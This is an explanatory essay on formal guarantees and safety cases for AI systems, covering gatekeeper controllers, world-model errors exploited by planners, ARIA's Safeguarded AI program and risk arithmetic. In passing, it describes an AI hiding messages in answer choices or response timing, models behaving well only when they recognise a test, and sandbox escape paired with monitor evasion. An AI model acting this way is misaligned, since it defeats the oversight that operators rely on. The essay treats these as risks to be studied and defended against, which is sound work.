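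It is harder to be sure that a monitor will act in time. Suppose the tank's monitor opens an emergency valve whenever it measures a disturbance above 1. If a storm adds 2 units while the level is at 8, the tank overflows before the monitor has a measurement to compare with the prediction.

A lower threshold would have left time to respond. If the threshold is 7 and the tank starts at 9 or below, ordinary disturbances never take the level above 9. The first minute of the storm can then raise the level only to 10, and the valve opens before anything spills. A monitor therefore helps only if the first event outside the model isn't enough to cause the harm. This is a further assumption about the world, and it concerns events the modelers did not expect.

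Ammann describes a related design called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be an AI system that nobody can analyze, may take any action that leaves a simple baseline controller able to take over safely. Suppose the AI can add up to 5 units of water a minute and the baseline controller removes 1. If disturbances never exceed 1, the baseline controller can hold any level up to 10. The gatekeeper therefore permits an action only if the level would be at most 10 after the worst disturbance. At level 5, the AI may add at most 4 units, because 5 + 4 + 1 = 10.

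The check covers only the next step or two and doesn't require a theory of what the AI will do next. People therefore need to know much less about the AI system, but just as much about the weather, since a disturbance of 2 would still take the tank to 11.

A backup controller can bring a car to a safe stop, but it can't undo the release of a virus or the disclosure of a secret. The gatekeeper has to judge irreversible actions like these correctly before allowing them, and a monitor may detect a mistake only afterwards.

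Dickson predicts that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that even these would be useful, because operators can verify the system again at the end of each period. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how a guarantee weakens over time. If a policy is safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and δ is 0.00001, this lower bound is about 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year.

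Dividing the year into 365 daily guarantees helps only if, between periods, people measure the starting state again, correct the model or decide whether to continue. Otherwise, the daily figures multiply to the same 0.5%.

### People in the world model

An AI system that affects people needs a model of how they will respond. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest a nondeterministic model. The modelers would specify a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier would have to check them all.

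The simplest sound model of human behavior allows a person to do anything. An automatic train brake can be safe under this model if it stops the train whatever the driver does. But every chatbot answer would fail the safety check, because the model allows a reader to respond to any answer, even a soup recipe, by hurting someone.

A narrower model has to rest on some fact about people. When a commenter asked Ammann how to over-approximate human psychology, another inferred from the post that the model could assume people are safe from manipulation by messages of fewer than N bits. Ammann had suggested limiting hidden messages by requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, a choice that carries at most one bit. A choice among k acceptable answers carries at most log₂ k bits, so a task with 1,024 acceptable schedules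 leaves room for a hidden message of up to 10 bits.

This limits communication if nothing else leaks. The commenter notes that an AI could also signal through how long it takes to answer. It doesn't limit influence in the same way, because even a single bit can do great harm if a general uses it to decide whether to launch an attack. Nobody knows a safe value of N, and an ordinary paragraph of English carries several hundred bits, so a cautious limit would probably rule out conversation.

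Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits large groups better, because individual differences average out. If a million households use electricity independently and each household's use typically varies by 50%, their total use typically varies by only 0.05%. But an AI system that sends all of them the same advice could make their use rise together, which would make the total vary much more.

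Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. This is the most serious objection, given the limits that Ammann accepts. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing power and water supplies would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but the AI systems that talk to people would still have no guarantee.

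Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a defender needs a more complete model than an attacker does. A burglar has to know about only one unlocked window, while the homeowner has to know about all of them. Similarly, an AI system could accurately plan one disaster with a model that omits most of the other ways to cause one.

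### Why planners find a model's errors

A model can predict ordinary events well and still be a dangerous basis for choosing actions. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is dangerous but the model rates it as safe. A plan chosen at random is unlikely to be one of these, but a planner that searches 100,000 plans for the most profitable one will encounter about 100 such plans. If dangerous shortcuts are profitable, they will be at the top of its list.

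Optimization can also use up a safety margin. For example, a controller might be able to add or remove up to 1 unit of water a minute, with the goal of storing as much as possible. If the model limits disturbances to 1, the best policy brings the level to 9 before each disturbance, so that the worst case is exactly 10. A disturbance of 2 would then raise the level to 11, while a tank that someone kept half full out of habit would stay within its limit.

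If w is in M, the certificate limits the real risk however the planner chose its policy. If w is outside M, a strong planner is more likely than a weak one to find the places where the model and the world differ. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about safety specifications, citing Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target).

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a small modeling error hurts play in a chess-like game on a 25-square board. A language model writes the game's rules as a Python program, which counts as "verified" if it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. This test does not prove the program correct. A search algorithm then uses the verified program to choose moves in real games.

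In the real game, if both players' generals were still alive at move 100, the player with more pieces won. The program treated the game as a draw. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

In the main comparison, Aguilar Martín used a handwritten program without the rule. It scored 40.4% over 2,400 games against an opponent that had the true rules, with a draw counted as half a win. A player with the true rules scored 49.5%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). Yet a program without the rule was right about at least 98% of the positions its own search visited.

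A language model then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, and none of their sample games had triggered the missing rule. These nine scored 15.4 points below the baseline, though other mistakes in the programs may have contributed to the larger loss. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and the loss was 2.4 points.

If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, a sample of N games misses the rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. When r is 2.5%, the chance of missing it is about 36% with 40 games and less than 1% with 200. If only one random game in 100,000 triggers the rule, 200 games miss it 99.8% of the time, yet a planner may still trigger it in every game. A run-time monitor wouldn't have helped the handwritten program either, because the program's only wrong prediction was about the result at move 100, when the game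 was already over.

A more promising remedy is to test the model in the situations that a planner will reach. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted, competent player exposed four errors. This fix took very little work, but it needed a trusted player and a real game that was harmless to play. The equivalent test for a power grid could mean deliberately putting the grid into rare and dangerous states.

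### Proofs about learned games

Aguilar Martín's programs passed tests, but nobody proved theorems about them. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar game and then proves theorems about them in Lean. The system plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that doesn't reveal the rules or goals. It writes its guesses about the rules as Python programs and, after each batch of actions, rechecks them against all its observations so far. It then simplifies the rules that pass and translates them into Lean.

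Pan and colleagues tested the proofs on two altered levels of a game in which a block crosses a grid and casts spells. Most actions use up part of a budget. The researchers searched the game's own program exhaustively and found that winning required a budget of 19 on level 4 and 36 on level 5. They set the budgets to 18 and 35 to make both levels unwinnable.

In all six runs, the system produced a kernel-checked proof that no sequence of actions wins under the rules it had learned, including sequences it had never tried. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary coding tools, produced no such proof in 12 runs. The system also reported the smallest budget that would allow a win:

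| Level | True minimum | Minimum reported in each run | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20, 19, 19 | 19, 19, 19 |
| 5 | 36 | 37, 36, 47 | 37, 36, 37 |

The figure of 37 counts the winning move, which is free, so it is not a real error. The 20 and the 47 are errors. In the run that gave 20, the system had not learned that the block can collect fuel by growing onto it. In the run that gave 47, it attributed a failed shot to limited range, when terrain had blocked the shot. The proofs were valid in both cases, but the model was not a sound over-approximation because the learned rules left out something the real game allows.

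Pan and colleagues then told the system only that a cheaper win existed. In both runs, it found and corrected the faulty rule within four more attempts and wrote new proofs. An engineer with a real safety problem would rarely get such a hint before an accident.

A correct answer does not show that the proof applies to the real game. Pan and colleagues checked each proof's central argument against the moves the real game allows. Five of the six arguments also held in the real game, though some needed additions and two came from the repaired versions of the proofs. The sixth proof gave the correct minimum, 19, but its model let the block collect fuel where the game does not and omitted a refund.

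A proof that winning within a budget is impossible can carry over to the real game even if the model is not an over-approximation. According to Pan and colleagues, it is enough for the model to reproduce every cheapest way of winning. If the real game had a win within the budget, it would have a cheapest one, and the model would contain it, which would contradict the proof.

For a safety proof, "winning" would mean causing a disaster, so the model would only need to include the easiest routes to disaster. This leaves less to model, but people would have to rule out any easier route that the model omits, which is hard. Pan and colleagues could search the game's program, but the real world has no such program.

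The same experiments give some support to Ammann's claim that writing assumptions down makes them easier to correct. Pan and colleagues put a wrong rule into an accurate model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move whose result the model predicted wrongly. On level 4, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the rules and the proof, and in 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used. Telling it which rule was wrong raised the figure only to 30. Random play succeeded in 12. Level 5 was much harder. Claude succeeded in three of 21 runs with the list, one without it, and only five of 21 when it knew which rule was wrong.

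### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a program, Safeguarded AI, that grew out of these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The plan has changed a lot since then. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains why ARIA canceled a planned phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

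Ammann has since become the director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million for that research into tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

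This is a sensible choice because a firewall handles data packets, which are far easier to describe completely than weather or people. It also moves the program toward work its critics already support. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favors using AI to write verified software, though he says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

ARIA's 2026 thesis still lists possible uses in physical systems, such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. The program's theorists are working on a common language for models that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. The language is meant to express both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The certificate needs both because each model m contains probabilities, while the choice among the models in M is left open.

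Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The program therefore also funds tools that help people audit both, for example by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

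## How much confidence a checked proof adds

Someone has to decide that the tank's controller is safe enough before the owner switches it on. In many industries, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, notes that British military contractors must maintain one throughout a contract. A machine-checked theorem can be part of the evidence. How much confidence it adds depends on how likely the proof was to be wrong before anyone checked it and how likely its assumptions are to be wrong anyway.

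### Doubt about logic and doubt about premises

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the tank, the main claim might be that the controller will not flood the building. The evidence could include the Lean file, rain records and pump tests, and the argument would be the reasoning from that evidence to the claim.

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into logic doubts, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and epistemic doubts, about the premises themselves and so about how much people know of the system and its surroundings. A suspicion that the tank proof skipped the case above 8 is a logic doubt, and a concern that the rain records are too short is an epistemic one.

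Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks proof tools can largely eliminate logic doubt. He proposes writing the skeleton of the whole safety case in logic, not only the proofs about software. Where the argument depends on judgment, he would use a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so" and attach the expert's reasons as a comment. Reviewers could then spend their time on the premises. In a later talk, Rushby (2017) separates reasoning steps, which follow by logic, from evidential steps, where people weigh several pieces of evidence and can't be certain of the result.

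Rushby also says that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft began with flawed system requirements or a mismatch between the system's requirements and the software's. If so, a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented them. But aircraft makers check their code exceptionally carefully, so these incidents only show which errors remain after that checking. Logic errors may still be common in software that is checked less carefully.

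### The risk that the argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has calculated that chance on the assumption that its own argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, meaning here that its premises are adequate and its reasoning is correct. Either A is true or it isn't, so

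P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs, is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

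Suppose a theorem shows that an AI system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, provided that the theorem's assumptions hold. Suppose also that the assumptions hold with probability 0.95, the derivation is correct with probability 0.99, and the two are independent. If the assumptions fail or the derivation is wrong, the chance of harm is 0.1.

1. The argument is sound with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. This case contributes 0.9405 × 0.000001, or slightly less than one in a million.
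2. The argument fails with probability 1 − 0.9405 = 0.0595. This case contributes 0.0595 × 0.1 = 0.00595.
3. The total is about 0.6%, or roughly 6,000 times the figure in the theorem.

If machine checking makes the derivation practically certain, the argument fails only when its assumptions fail. The total risk then falls to about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is about a sixth lower than without machine checking.

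Checking a proof helps only in the cases where the assumptions hold and the derivation is wrong. If a is the probability that the assumptions hold, d the probability that the derivation is right, and h the chance of harm when either fails, then checking lowers the risk by almost exactly a · (1 − d) · h. With h still at 0.1, other values of a and d give very different results:

| Assumptions hold | Derivation right, before checking | Risk before | Risk after | Share removed |
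|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5.05% | 5.00% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.40% | 0.50% | 79% |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.10% | 0.0011% | 99% |

Checking adds the most confidence when people have good reason to trust the assumptions but little reason to trust the derivation. The last row could describe a communication protocol running on well-understood hardware, while the first row is closer to a theorem about an AI agent's effect on the public.

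Whether bad derivations and bad assumptions occur independently makes little difference in the example. If derivations went wrong only when assumptions did too, the risk before checking would be 0.5%, and if the two never went wrong together, it would be 0.6%. The value of h, the chance of disaster after a failed argument, matters more, and Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest quantity to estimate. Using one value for both kinds of failure also overstates the benefit of checking, because a flawed proof often has a true conclusion. If a bad derivation alone carried a 1% chance of harm instead of 10%, the risk before checking would be about 0.51%, and checking would remove only a fiftieth of it.

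Ord and colleagues have no direct figures for how often derivations in risk assessments are wrong, so they look at error rates in other fields. Hospital staff make dose errors about 1–2% of the time, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. They settle on one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. At that rate, an argument with 30 independent steps has a 3% chance of containing a mistake, and one with 300 steps has a 26% chance. These numbers are rough, but the chance of a mistake grows with length, so machine checking matters a great deal for software proofs, which can run to millions of lines.

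Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof assistant's kernel checks only the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. A machine-checked derivation from the same model would have given the same wrong prediction.

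The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York, is a closer parallel to a safety case. Physicists had calculated that its annual risk of destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below two in a billion. Their argument took around 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to collect evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a tiny risk. A proof assistant could have checked the 30 steps but would have missed this gap, because it was in the model.

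When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that in general, though, extra uncertainty could lower an estimate as easily as raise it.

### Where a figure of 95% could come from

The result depends heavily on the probability that the assumptions hold, and the 0.95 was invented for the example. Real safety cases rest on many assumptions, so a high probability that all of them hold is hard to justify. With ten independent assumptions, each needs a probability of about 0.995 for the total to reach 0.95. If each had 0.95, the chance that all ten held would be only about 60%. Past experience with similar proofs is one guide to choosing the figure. Testers who examined three verified distributed systems found 16 bugs, all outside the verified protocols, so a figure of 95% for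 a new system of that kind would need justification.

Testing also provides evidence. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. That would be more than 8,000 years of testing at one trial a day, or nearly six at one a minute. Rushby says in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that testing can reach software failure rates of about one in a thousand, but that lower rates are notoriously hard to quantify. By the same formula, a rate of one in a thousand takes only 3,000 trials.

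Good reasons to expect no faults can reduce the number of trials. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, describes combining confidence that a system has no faults with a modest record of failure-free operation. Applied to the example, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Before testing, people give a probability of 0.95 to the assumptions holding, in which case failures are negligible. Otherwise the system fails in some unknown fraction q of trials.
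2. After n clean trials, the chance that the assumptions are wrong and the next trial fails is at most 0.05 · q(1 − q)ⁿ / 0.95.
3. If q is large, testing would almost certainly have exposed it. If q is tiny, the next trial will probably succeed anyway. The worst case is in between, at about q = 1/n, where q(1 − q)ⁿ is about 0.37/n.
4. The risk from bad assumptions is therefore at most about 0.02/n.

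About 20,000 clean trials, rather than three million, are enough to bring this below one in a million. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 95%, which still needs its own justification.

Both calculations also require the trials to be representative of use. Testing the tank over a summer gives little evidence about November storms. AI systems add another difficulty, since a model may notice a test and behave differently. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, running three million clean tests instead of one adds no evidence about how it behaves in use. OpenAI wants its training teams to track this behavior, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's guidelines for safety cases.

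In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can fully verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because influences from outside the model can always affect the system. Correct predictions confirm a model only partially, since a different model could have made the same predictions, or two errors could have cancelled out. For example, a model that overstates both the rain and the leaks by 0.3 units a minute predicts the tank's level perfectly until the leaks freeze shut.

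Their argument rules out a probability of 1, but not one of 0.95. It also weakens a safety case less than it weakens a claim that the model is true, because a safety case needs only an adequate model. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires. For example, a loose upper limit on rainfall can be adequate even if the hydrology behind it is wrong.

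AI world models have a related problem. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a model can predict well without containing the information a safety claim needs. Learned models capture which things tend to occur together, whereas a safety case has to consider what would happen if conditions changed. In old records of the tank, for example, pumping and high water often occur together because the controller pumps water out when the level is high. A model that learned only this correlation from the records might predict a lower level if the pump were switched off.

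Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, also notes that operating assumptions and safety limits usually remain outside the learned model. An autonomous car validated in clear weather has to detect fog and work out how the fog affects its braking. Zou proposes adding causal structure, explicit uncertainty and operating limits to world models. These are sensible requirements, but the post does not test a model that meets them.

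A second safety argument can help when nobody can raise confidence in the first above 95%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three arguments about black holes, each covering the case where the previous one fails. The first was that any black hole the machine produced would quickly evaporate. The second was that one that didn't evaporate probably couldn't shed its electric charge. The third was that even a stable, uncharged one would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

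The owner of the tank could fit an overflow pipe. If the pipe works 95% of the time, whatever has gone wrong with the controller, it cuts a 0.5% risk of flooding to 0.025%. A second proof from the same assumptions would leave the risk at 0.5%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar strategy of "defense in depth", with sandboxes during research and close monitoring once staff use a model. The benefit depends on the layers failing independently, and a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at evading a monitor.

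### Does mathematics earn undeserved trust?

The calculations so far assume that people give a checked proof the weight it deserves. But a reader who sees "one in a million" and "machine-checked" on the same page may stop looking for problems, and the proof could then make the decision worse.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics impresses people. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing and one about former prisoners looking for work, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. For each participant, one abstract ended with an extra sentence containing an equation. Eriksson had taken the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

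| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant overall and in the humanities and "other" groups. Experience did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson concludes that the bias was absent among people with degrees in science or medicine. This is too confident for medicine, because that group had only 16 people, too few to distinguish no effect from one as large as in the humanities.

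This experiment is only weak evidence about AI safety cases. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and they judged short abstracts instead of a document they were responsible for. The average effect was modest, less than a quarter of the standard deviation. A machine-checked theorem also isn't nonsense, unlike the mathematics in the experiment, and Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics made the difference. Still, the executives and officials who decide about AI systems often have no such training, so it would be careless to assume that they are unaffected.

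In a review of formality in safety cases, Graydon found 20 papers that proposed putting safety arguments, or similar ones, into a formal language. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none of the 20 offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Graydon credits only Rushby with saying clearly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

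Graydon uses a fictional Desert Bank to show what a checker can miss. A logic program is given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and it concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The program applies its rules correctly, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and a riverbank in the second. Only a person who knows what the symbols stand for can find the mistake, as with the tank theorem that became an AI theorem when someone renamed its variables.

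Graydon also cites a study by William Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 flaws in three safety arguments. In 16 cases the arguers had used the wrong reasons for a claim, and in 10 their language was ambiguous. The rest included missing evidence, irrelevant evidence and hasty generalizations. None of the seven kinds of flaw was strictly a matter of logical form, so the arguers could not have relied on a proof checker to catch any of them. He also warns that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read an argument written in logic, although they are among the people it is meant to inform.

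Three arguments are a small sample, but the finding fits the risk calculation. If the steps of an ordinary safety argument are short and rarely invalid, d is already close to 1 and checking them adds little confidence. This counts against Rushby's proposal to formalize the whole case, but not against citing a checked theorem about software as one piece of evidence. People make mistakes in long proofs about code, and the record of verified software suggests that checking removes nearly all of them.

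### What formalizing does for the assumptions

The risk calculation also leaves out a benefit. It treats the assumptions as fixed, but writing a proof can change what people know about them.

The kernel rejects a proof with a missing premise, so an author who has relied on one without noticing has to add it. A reviewer can also delete a premise and rerun the check, a kind of "what-if" exploration that Rushby recommends to people who evaluate safety cases. If the proof still checks, the premise was unnecessary and nobody has to test it. If the proof fails, the step where it fails shows what the premise was for.

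In the tank example, the hypothesis `dist` limits the disturbance to between −1 and 1, but the proof uses only the upper limit. Leaks can be any size, since they only lower the level. The theorem still holds if `dist` is weakened to d ≤ 1, so the owner can stop measuring leaks and spend the money on a better rain gauge.

Graydon points out that deleting a premise is a crude test when evidence is a matter of degree, such as a measurement of how long a program takes to run. A more general theorem handles this better. Suppose the controller adds 1 unit at or below a threshold T and otherwise removes P units, and the disturbance never exceeds D. The same two-case proof works whenever

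T + 1 + D ≤ 10 and D ≤ P.

These inequalities give the margin for each assumption. With T = 8 and P = 1, the largest safe disturbance is exactly 1, so there is no margin. With the stronger pump described earlier (T = 7.5 and P = 1.5), that limit rises to 1.5. An engineer who measured disturbances of 0.9 could see that the stronger pump leaves much more room for measurement error.

Formal proofs can also make the assumptions easier to test. In Rushby's example, a simulation of a car braking contains detailed equations for its deceleration, but a safety proof may need only a maximum stopping distance. Doubts about that one limit are easier to resolve than doubts about all the equations.

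Security engineering provides some support for this, though not from experiments. Charles Haley and colleagues, in a 2008 paper included in Graydon's survey, split a security argument in two. A formal outer argument derives the security requirement from premises such as "only staff in human resources have valid credentials", and informal inner arguments defend those premises. They report that building the outer argument first reveals which premises are critical. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner ones. Haley and colleagues replied that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner ones test, but Graydon observes that they don't explain why the outer argument has to be formal.

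A careful informal argument could list the same premises, but with a proof assistant the list doesn't depend on how careful the author was. The list covers only what the derivation needs, so it leaves out the claim that `x t` is the level in a real tank, and any hazards that nobody put in the model. Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that a list of hazards is complete than to show that the listed knowledge is correct.

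### What a safety case should disclose

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

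卜 describes several rules that would help expose a bad assumption. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan to pause every affected run.

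The dissent report resembles a recommendation by Ord and colleagues, who suggest that one team assess a risk while a second argues that the danger is real. None of the measures that 卜 describes requires the safety case to list its assumptions. The pause plan seems to need such a requirement, because staff can't tell whether a new finding invalidates a safety case unless they know what the case depends on. Graydon's summary of what safety arguments have to communicate in other industries does include the designers' assumptions about how people will use the system.

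If a safety case cites a checked theorem, readers also need to know how the theorem could mislead them. Rushby (2016) lists questions to ask about any formal verification, such as whether the verified property means what people think it means, whether the assumptions about the environment are right, and whether the model covers only part of the problem. Together with the failures described in earlier sections, his questions suggest disclosures like these:

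| What to disclose | For the tank |
|---|---|
| The theorem in plain language, and what its definitions leave out | The modeled level never exceeds 10. The theorem does not cover a dry tank or a flood in the room below. |
| How people checked the proof | The version of Lean, the axioms, and the kernels that accepted the file |
| Each hypothesis, its margin and the evidence for it | Disturbances must not exceed 1. The highest in ten years of records was 0.9. |
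| Assumptions that are not in the file | The gauge, the compiler, the processor and the pump work as the model says |
| Who compared the definitions and the model with the real system | A plumber and an engineer who did not write the proof |
| What would reveal a failed assumption, and what happens next | A disturbance above 1 opens an emergency valve, perhaps too late |
| The total risk, including the risk if the argument is wrong | About 0.5%, with the reasons for each estimate |

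The last row is a guess about failed assumptions, but leaving it out amounts to setting the probability of failure to zero, which is also a guess and a much worse one. Developers may still resist including it because a guess looks unscientific next to a theorem. A range would show the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the assumptions have a 1% to 10% chance of failing, and harm would follow in 1% to 50% of those cases, the total risk is between about 0.01% and 5%. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system should see that range beside the theorem's figure of one in a million.
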